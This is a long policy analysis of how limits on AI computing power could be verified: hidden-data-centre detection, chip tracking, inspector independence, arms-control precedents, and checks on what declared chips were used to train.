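A provider that turns away a suspicious customer loses the sale. At $2 per chip-hour, renting out 758 H100s brings in about $13 million a year. The chip exporter must also investigate the data centre's customers, but it too earns more when the data centre is full. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that executives worked to lift holds that their compliance staff had placed on shipments, and a sales director at a cloud company would have the same motive.

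BIS could check what a provider tells it against evidence from other sources. The manufacturer's sales records show how many chips went to a site. If 5,000 H100s went there and the operator's contracts cover 3,800, the operator has to explain how the other 1,200 are used. Bank records can confirm who pays the bills, and a company in Dubai whose payments always come from Shenzhen should be investigated further. Both checks need the cooperation of foreign companies or governments, although BIS could make access to the records a condition of a licence.

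It could also copy the shell-company experiment. An investigator could pose as a new customer with little paperwork and an evasive answer about ownership, ask several providers for 800 H100s and see which ones agreed. This would cost little, because a provider would fail the test by agreeing, before any chips were switched on. It would also show how providers act when they believe a sale is real.

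## Finding undeclared data centres

Cloud providers' records, location checks and site visits are useful only if officials know that a data centre exists. If a government declares ten data centres and hides an eleventh, inspectors could measure the ten perfectly and still underestimate the country's total computing power. Any cap on that total depends on nobody having a large hidden stock of chips.

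### What gives a data centre away

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which data centres must release outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps large AI data centres, lists three features to look for in satellite images: cooling equipment (usually rows of boxes with fans on top), backup diesel generators lined up beside the building, and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

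Cooling equipment also indicates a data centre's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

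Permits can reveal a site before it opens. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their generators, and the application may include the owner's name and blueprints. Other countries publish less, and a government hiding its own data centre would presumably publish nothing about it.

A data centre also draws almost the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. The electricity company can see this in its records, but foreign inspectors would need its cooperation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, suggests also watching who buys the equipment needed to build and run data centres.

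The people who build, repair and guard a hidden data centre can also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on people to find such sites, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, and treats satellite images as a supplement.

### How the signals fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a data centre would look like at three sizes, assuming that each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt.

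| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other steady users of that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Many mid-size businesses |

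The largest of the three is conspicuous because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, cooling towers are common on very large commercial buildings, but only 3% of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have one.

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents would probably use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that look unremarkable on a mid-size building. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

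Power records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. That estimate is probably too low, but inspectors could visit that many. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and inspectors would also have to distinguish a hidden one from millions of ordinary businesses.

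Smaller sites also have fewer people who might report them. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden data centre has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 63% if a hundred people know, but under 10% if only ten do.

The conversion from megawatts to chips is approximate. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, including servers and network equipment, so 10 megawatts would run about 6,700. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so if satellites can find anything above 10 megawatts, the computing power that can go undetected below that threshold will grow with each generation of chips.

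### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They base this on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every one below that size.

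Only four data centres in the sample were below 10 megawatts, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it can't show where in that range detection begins to fail. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that finds half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for the classifier, which would matter greatly in a search of a whole country. If the country has a million large buildings and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out about a thousand buildings.

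The paper acknowledges that its 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public information. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but a more thorough search might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may already be able to do so.

The figure could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. The group found some of these buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centres there, and confirmed them by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They would have been much harder to identify without the news report and a known building for comparison. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

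### Deliberate concealment

Clymer's results provide little information about owners who try to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They describe the effects of concealment as little studied and very uncertain. For example, an owner who generates electricity on site doesn't appear in the grid's records.

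*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres. But each pixel in a thermal image from the Landsat 8 satellite is 100 metres across, so a building of 2,000 square metres would fill only a fifth of one. Newer commercial satellites take much sharper thermal images, which can show that a building is hot. Many factories are also hot, so heat alone doesn't identify a data centre.

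Teague and colleagues studied an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect the cluster's heat, but it would be very hard to keep running. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and common repairs include unplugging a part or cleaning a connector by hand. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings easier ways to hide a data centre.

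An undersea data centre may be easiest to detect during construction, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it would need. On land, free satellite images show cleared ground and new roofs, often months before the chips are running. That would be early enough to prevent a forbidden training run, but it doesn't help with sites finished before an agreement takes effect.

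Undeclared computing power may be even easier to hide in a declared data centre. If an estimate based on cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of 1.4, an owner who declares 200 megawatts might have another 80 that satellites would not reveal, eight times the amount they can supposedly detect elsewhere. Inspectors would have to search the site, including for secret rooms, as Baker proposed in 2023.

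### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another way to look for hidden computing power is to work out who owns the chips that manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified which companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. These figures are evidently in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

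Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting all makes of chip, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI estimated ownership without tracing individual chips. Nvidia has said its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data divides that half among the five companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

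Chinese companies own 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and 3.36 million are in a category called "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of this too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

Most of the remainder probably isn't hidden. "Other" includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, openly rents out 850 megawatts of active data centres, enough for more than half a million H100s. A million chips with no known owner could also be spread over thousands of ordinary server rooms.

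But a million is not a firm upper bound either. The estimates count chips by owner, not by location, so a well-known company could still have an undeclared data centre. The main figures for China also leave out smuggled chips, which manufacturers would have recorded as sales to someone else. And the remainder, listed as "Other", is sensitive to small errors in the rest of the accounts. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that outdated figures for Oracle had inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026), which is as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's bound.

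The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the "Other" category would hold nearly 9 million of them if its share stayed the same.

Researchers now know more about where AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 15% for the share of the world's AI chips held in data centres that Epoch AI had located. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It concentrates on large sites and may be missing many below 100 megawatts. Epoch AI also maintains a database, updated in November, that uses customs and production data to estimate how AI chips are distributed around the world. False customs declarations, like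 those alleged in several smuggling cases, would distort these estimates.

### What treaties would need to find

Some treaty proposals limit the speed of a cluster, and these limits can be converted directly into a number of H100s running at peak 16-bit speed. The last column compares each limit with the 10,000 H100-equivalents that satellites can reliably detect.

| Proposal | Effect of passing the limit | Limit in H100s | Compared with the detectable size |
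|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Ban | About 101,000 | 10 times as large |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | About 10,100 | About the same |
| Aguirre | Licence | About 1,010 | A tenth |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | About 101 | A hundredth |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 | About a six-hundredth |

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw perhaps 16 to 24 kilowatts, so satellites won't find them. Scher and colleagues propose supplementing satellites with a register of chip locations and protection for whistleblowers. But if someone keeps two servers off the register, inspectors will probably learn of them only from a person who knows about them.

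The gap matters more when the limit on training is lower. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 operations at which Scher and colleagues would ban training in about a month, in a building with cooling equipment like a hotel's. The proposals that ban training above 10^27 operations are much easier to enforce, because even 100,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to reach that limit, at a site that would be difficult to hide.

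An owner could divide those 100,000 chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that data centres with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Twenty such data centres would hold all 100,000 chips, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

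### Tracking chips from the factory

Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Very few companies can make AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory used with them. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored building. Any factory they could not track would have to stop production.

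Inspectors could avoid most of the difficulty with small sites by recording each chip before anyone decides whether to put it in a cluster of 16 or 100,000. Stealing a few chips in transit would still be easier than stealing a few thousand. Making chips in a secret factory is not a realistic way around inspection for now, because plants that can make advanced AI chips are too large and complex to hide.

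If the tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement begins. But that search has to account for every chip already sold, and it gets harder the longer governments wait. The stock of computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, so each year adds more than all earlier years combined.

The same growth would make the older chips less important over time. If that growth continued after tracking began, chips sold before then would make up 38% of the world's computing power after one year and 15% after two. That would reassure a government worried about a rival secretly overtaking it, but would do little to help enforce a ban on training above a fixed amount of computation, because the hidden chips could reach that amount just as quickly. A treaty that restricted chip production would also keep the older chips' share high.

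To find existing chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare them and inspectors then visit, count them and install cameras to check that they stay. This would miss any chips that owners don't declare. Manufacturers' sales records could show which chips are missing from the declarations, but not always where resold chips ended up. The US requires manufacturers to keep these records for only five years, so records of the first H100 exports, from late 2022, could start to disappear in late 2027. Extending that period would cost little, and inspectors could not reconstruct the records later.

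## Who verifies, and whom the verifier must trust

Inspectors who know where a country's AI chips are must still decide whose account of those chips to believe. A check is independent of a party if that party could not falsify the result without a high risk of detection. A check can be independent of a data centre's owner but depend completely on the chips' manufacturer.

### Independence from whom

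Four kinds of independence matter for compute rules. A verifier is independent of the regulated firm if the firm can't choose, pay or dismiss her. She is independent of the chip's maker if her result doesn't depend on the maker's keys, software or assurances. She is independent of the state that wrote the rule if that state can't dictate her findings. The evidence is independent if the regulated firm couldn't have staged or altered it, whoever examines it.

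An independent inspector can still be shown unreliable evidence. The Commerce Department officials who visited the warehouse in the Super Micro case did not work for the buyer, but prosecutors say that brokers had moved the serial-number stickers the day before. Evidence can also be good when the person who supplies it is not independent. If a data centre's employee sends the regulator its electricity bills, the regulator can check them by asking the power company for its copies.

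A chip's owner would struggle to fake a signed location reply, but BIS would still depend on Nvidia's record of which key belongs to which chip. An American satellite photograph of cooling towers depends on neither the owner nor Nvidia. But it might not convince a Chinese official, who would have only Washington's word that nobody had altered it.

How independent a verifier must be depends on who might cheat. When BIS enforces its own export controls, it mainly has to watch for cheating by sellers and buyers. Under a treaty, governments are themselves regulated, so a report from a government's own inspectors is a form of self-reporting.

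### From self-reports to evidence that anyone can check

The EU's training threshold relies on self-reports, the least independent kind of check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that outside checks are still needed, but it would accept self-reports as a starting point because more sophisticated checks built into chips would take years to reach enough of the world's hardware.

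An auditor hired by the firm it inspects may want that firm's business again next year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

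The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most, but all of them would be easy to copy. For example, the January 2026 chip rule lets the exporter choose the laboratory that tests its shipment, but BIS could assign laboratories at random and retest a few chips itself.

Government inspectors don't depend on the firm for their fees, although their superiors may be reluctant to damage an important industry. Inspectors from a rival state have strong reason to look hard for violations, but they also have reason to exaggerate what they find and to spy. Chemical-weapons inspectors guard against exaggeration by sending samples to at least two laboratories and letting the inspected country keep part of each sample.

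Some evidence requires no trust in an inspector. An underground nuclear test registers on seismometers in many countries, so a government that doubts an accusation can check its own recordings. The closest equivalent for chips is the timed reply. The United States and China could each run a landmark server in Singapore, so neither would have to trust the other's clock. But both would still have to trust the key inside the chip, and therefore the company that put it there.

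### Who appoints, who pays and who can overrule

Inspectors in other fields already work under several different arrangements. The table compares three of them with an ordinary company audit.

| Inspector | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can block or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear inspector | The agency, though a state can refuse individuals | Member states, through the agency's budget | The agency's board decides whether a state has complied; the UN Security Council can impose penalties |
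| Chemical-weapons challenge inspector | The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Member states, though an accuser who abuses the procedure may have to pay | Three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection |
| Resident bank examiner | The supervising agency | The banks, through compulsory fees to the agency | Senior officials at the agency; the bank can appeal |
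| Ordinary company auditor | The company | The company | The company can change auditors; regulators decide whether to act |

A state's right to refuse individual inspectors protects it from spies, but the state can also use this right to exclude good inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors. The agency said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. A compute treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may reject, or allow it to reject them only before they start work.

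Challenge inspections carry stronger formal powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection of any site in another, and the host has no right to refuse. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it. Inspectors must get inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of reaching the country, and until then the host must record the vehicles that leave. Yet by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no state had requested one. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence sources to justify a request, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

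These terms would work better for a limit on chips than for a limit on training. With more than four days' warning, an owner could easily stop a training run and delete its logs, but could hardly remove thousands of servers unnoticed.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps resident examiners working full time at the largest ones, so they don't have to announce a visit. Banks pay for this supervision but cannot choose the examiner, which removes much of the problem that the Gujarat auditors had. But an examiner who spends years alongside a bank's staff may start to see things their way, and her own agency can overrule her. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, claimed in a 2013 lawsuit that it had fired her for refusing to change a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this,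 and a judge dismissed the case.

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. If the state follows the usual practice for company audits, developers will choose and pay their auditors. Annual audits can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but they are less useful for enforcing a training limit, because a forbidden run could finish months before the auditor arrives.

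### Why parties refuse close inspection

Better inspectors don't help if a state won't let them in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain such refusals with a model of two states, one that might secretly build weapons and one that might monitor it. Their argument has five steps.

1. The first state would gain by cheating, so the second will accept a deal only if it is likely to catch violations.
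2. Satellites and spies sometimes make detection likely enough on their own. If they don't, the first state has to open its facilities.
3. Open facilities reveal more than compliance. Inspectors at a military base may also learn how to attack it.
4. The monitoring state cannot reliably promise never to use what it learns.
5. The first state therefore accepts monitoring only up to some level. If deterring it from cheating takes more than that, no deal is possible.

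The minimum level of monitoring comes from comparing what a cheater expects to lose with what it expects to gain. If we ignore the small discount for waiting one period, the model's condition is:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit from the deal that the cheater loses if the other side finds out, G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying. The first bracket includes λ because, in the model, a successful violation becomes known at once, as a new weapon might.

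Suppose λ is 20%, S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.5. Monitoring then needs at least a 22% chance of catching an attempt. If G, the gain from cheating, doubles to 20, the minimum rises to 84%. A state that would accept inspections with at most a 50% chance of catching an attempt could make the first deal but not the second.

AI developers could also hide a successful violation by using a forbidden model only internally. If monitoring were the only way to discover the violation, the chance of detection in the first example would have to be about 38% instead of 22%.

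In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the first state could open its facilities until any cheating was certain to be detected. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, and that the parties must also fear what else inspectors would learn.

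Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. The obstruction made other countries suspect that Iraq still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept comprehensive limits without them. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which governments could count by spying. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the settings they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, though the trade-off between verifying limits and keeping weaknesses secret need not have caused all of that spending.

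### Secrets inside a data centre

The trade-off is worst when the inspected object is small, resembles permitted equipment or is kept near other secrets. A large cluster of AI chips is fairly easy to see, but it may hold a company's best model, its customers' data and a government's intelligence work.

A dishonest inspector with access to the right machine could steal a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A nuclear inspector would find it harder to walk away with a useful amount of plutonium. The data centre also holds customers' secrets, and most of those customers would have no say in the treaty.

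Inspectors could learn a lot without access to the model. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that information about chip inventories, networks and use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of brief compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the other side could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

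Better technology therefore has mixed effects, as Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. Daley describes how this could become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspections, which make the government fear spying even more.

Technical evidence doesn't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they would mistake an earthquake for a test, but politicians had to decide how much of that risk to accept. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

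### Checks that reveal little

Harack and colleagues reply that the trade-off depends on how specific the check is. An inspector who learns only that a data centre stayed within its limit learns nothing worth stealing. The remaining work is to design checks that reveal little more than this.

They try not to make the problem too easy. They assume that developers can split training among small, distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that.

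Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could already verify an agreement to pool computing resources for a shared project. They could also share AI chips or knowledge about risks, provided the giver can tolerate some chance of misuse. States could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. Verification of AI-enabled weapons would remain limited even then.

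The five-year estimate relies on checks that keep most information from the inspector, such as running tests on encrypted records in a neutral data centre. Simpler proposals include keeping AI chips away from other military equipment, so that inspectors would have less to discover by accident. Armies may also want to hide where their chips are, to protect them from attack. One proposal is to inspect chips inside a shipping container, attach monitoring equipment and let the owner move the container to an undisclosed place.

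This is a good reply to the claim that AI agreements can never be verified, but it doesn't show that a treaty on training would work now. Its assumptions about technology are pessimistic, but its conclusion also requires governments to want the system enough to build it. Experts also disagree about whether the hardware is feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress.

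Managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows, needs less new technology. A host can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens and let inspectors enter a few rooms chosen at random by the inspectors instead of every room. In a data centre, the same approach would let inspectors count servers and test a random sample without seeing customers' files. Managed access could enforce a limit on the number of chips, but not a rule about what they compute.

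### The dispute over the H20

Many technical checks require trust in a chip instead of an inspector. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

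Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, said a few days later that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that manufacturers should never build such features in.

The denial is plausible, because a secret backdoor would threaten Nvidia's sales everywhere if anyone found it. Beijing also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But Nvidia had no practical way to prove its denial. Harack and colleagues note that chip companies guard their designs closely, and that nobody can feasibly check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip. Techniques that might do so would destroy the chip.

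American tracking rules make it harder for Nvidia to assure Chinese customers that no one else can control its chips. A signed reply giving a chip's location doesn't let anyone control the chip, but a Chinese customer can't easily confirm that the software sending the reply does nothing else. American officials would have similar doubts about a check that ran on Huawei's chips.

A separate monitoring device, attached to the servers' network or power supply, avoids some of this distrust. Both sides could examine a simple device more easily than an advanced chip, and could make it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused work to develop and install, much less time than adding a new function to AI chips would take. Baker and colleagues write that owners could add some of these devices to chips they already have.

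The two sides could also take apart a random sample of the devices and use the rest. As with fake chips, a sample of 59 would probably expose the tampering if a saboteur had altered one device in twenty. But if only one in a thousand had been altered, the chance of finding one would be about 6%, which is little protection for a site where one bad device could leak a model.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

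The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026 but have not announced any plan to verify limits on it. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Before the November meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

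An alert channel relies on self-reports, because each government decides what to tell the other. Public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be especially hard to verify, since an inspector would need access to military systems and to how officers use them. A wider agreement also looks unlikely for now, as the two presidents took different positions that week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*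 (2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend talks in which the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating an arms-control-style deal or discussing export controls. They want each delegation to include technical experts as well as senior officials.

Experts could work on verification before their governments agree to any limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 test-ban treaty used many of their ideas. Daley proposes similar joint tests for AI, in much shorter cycles, to find out what each monitoring system can detect and what secrets it reveals. Laboratories and independent scientists could start this work unofficially.

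## Checking what declared chips have been used for

Inspectors can count the servers in a data centre and check that they are genuine, but a server looks the same whether it spent last month answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. To enforce a limit on training, they need evidence of what the chips did, and the developer will want to supply it without handing over its model, data or code.

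### Snapshots, training records and reruns

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model), Shavit (2023) proposed a five-step method for checking what declared chips have been used for.

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's parameters that the chip holds in memory. The owner stores this snapshot. The chip calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single number, and saves the hash where only the built-in software can write.
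2. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The verifier gets only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching snapshot and the record of the training run it came from.
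5. In a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, they restart training from a few of the saved copies and see whether the next copy comes out nearly the same.

The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just in time. The copies only have to match approximately, since small hardware variations make even identical training runs diverge. Rerunning a few segments takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

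Once a record has passed, the same cluster can add up the training computation, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model, and report to the inspectors only whether the rules were met. The inspectors would still need a clear rule about which steps to count.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a company with 100,000 H100s uses twice that to train a model. Snapshots from the first half of the run don't prove a violation, because the company could have stopped at the limit, so inspectors using Shavit's method look for snapshots from the second half. At 40% of peak speed, that half would keep 9,750 chips busy for 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the second half will produce about 29,000 snapshots, and the inspectors need to find only one of them.

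A chip picked at random has a 9.75% chance of having taken part. If it did, the chance that it took at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Each inspected chip therefore has about a 9.3% chance of exposing the run. For a 90% chance of detection, the inspectors need to check:

n = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.093) ≈ 24 chips

| Computation beyond the limit | Chips used for 30 days | Chips to inspect |
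|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,750 | 24 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 975 | 248 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 98 | About 2,500 |

Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the developer, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection.

Shavit estimated that it would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, to look for runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. This estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspectors needed grows with the world's total computing power, so the same method would take about 400 for the stock of chips expected at the end of 2026, and more than twice as many a year later if growth continued at its recent pace.

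### False training records

A developer could try to invent a record of harmless training that leads to the same snapshot. Computer scientists had already studied a similar problem, called proof of learning, in which someone must prove they trained a model, and other researchers found ways to fool the early methods. Shavit's version is harder because the developer knows the true record and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training.

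One defence is to make the developer submit hashes of its settings and data before training starts, when it can't know which parameters the snapshots will capture. The rules could also require every run to start from parameters produced by an agreed random-number generator, which would stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones. But submitting data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become training data during the run. Developers rely on reinforcement learning much more than they did in 2023, so this gap has become more serious.

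AI chips also run other programs, such as climate simulations. Shavit found no simple way to tell which jobs should produce snapshots, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now. The guarantee would then cover only the chips whose owners agreed to monitoring.

### A working test on small models

In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma built a system that does much of what Shavit described, though they designed it to let researchers prove how they had trained a published model. The software takes a fingerprint of the model at every update, links the fingerprints in a signed chain and repeats about 1% of the updates. If a trainer falsified 300 updates, the repeats would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them.

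They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their largest test, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system almost always detected undeclared training data when there was enough of it to corrupt a model's behaviour.

This is good evidence that the method can work without slowing training much, but the speed tests used only two chips at a time, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The system also relies on disguised software running on the trainer's machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy or change. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but a government that wanted to cheat would put much more effort into breaking the software.

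Cryptography could remove the need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove that a particular model produced an output, or that each training update followed from the declared data. The second kind of proof would suit a training limit, but producing it is very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the 125-billion-parameter model in the EU example. Another kind of proof, which takes less computation, shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score, but not how much computation went into the model.

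### Chip-hours that nobody has explained

An accurate record of one training run doesn't show what the chips were used for the rest of the time. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose "compute accounting", in which the owner lists everything its chips did, inspectors check the list, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 95% of them, the other 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations at 40% of peak speed. An owner who used the unconfirmed hours every month could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in two months, but would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^25. A 5% error is therefore tolerable under the higher limit but probably not under the lower one.

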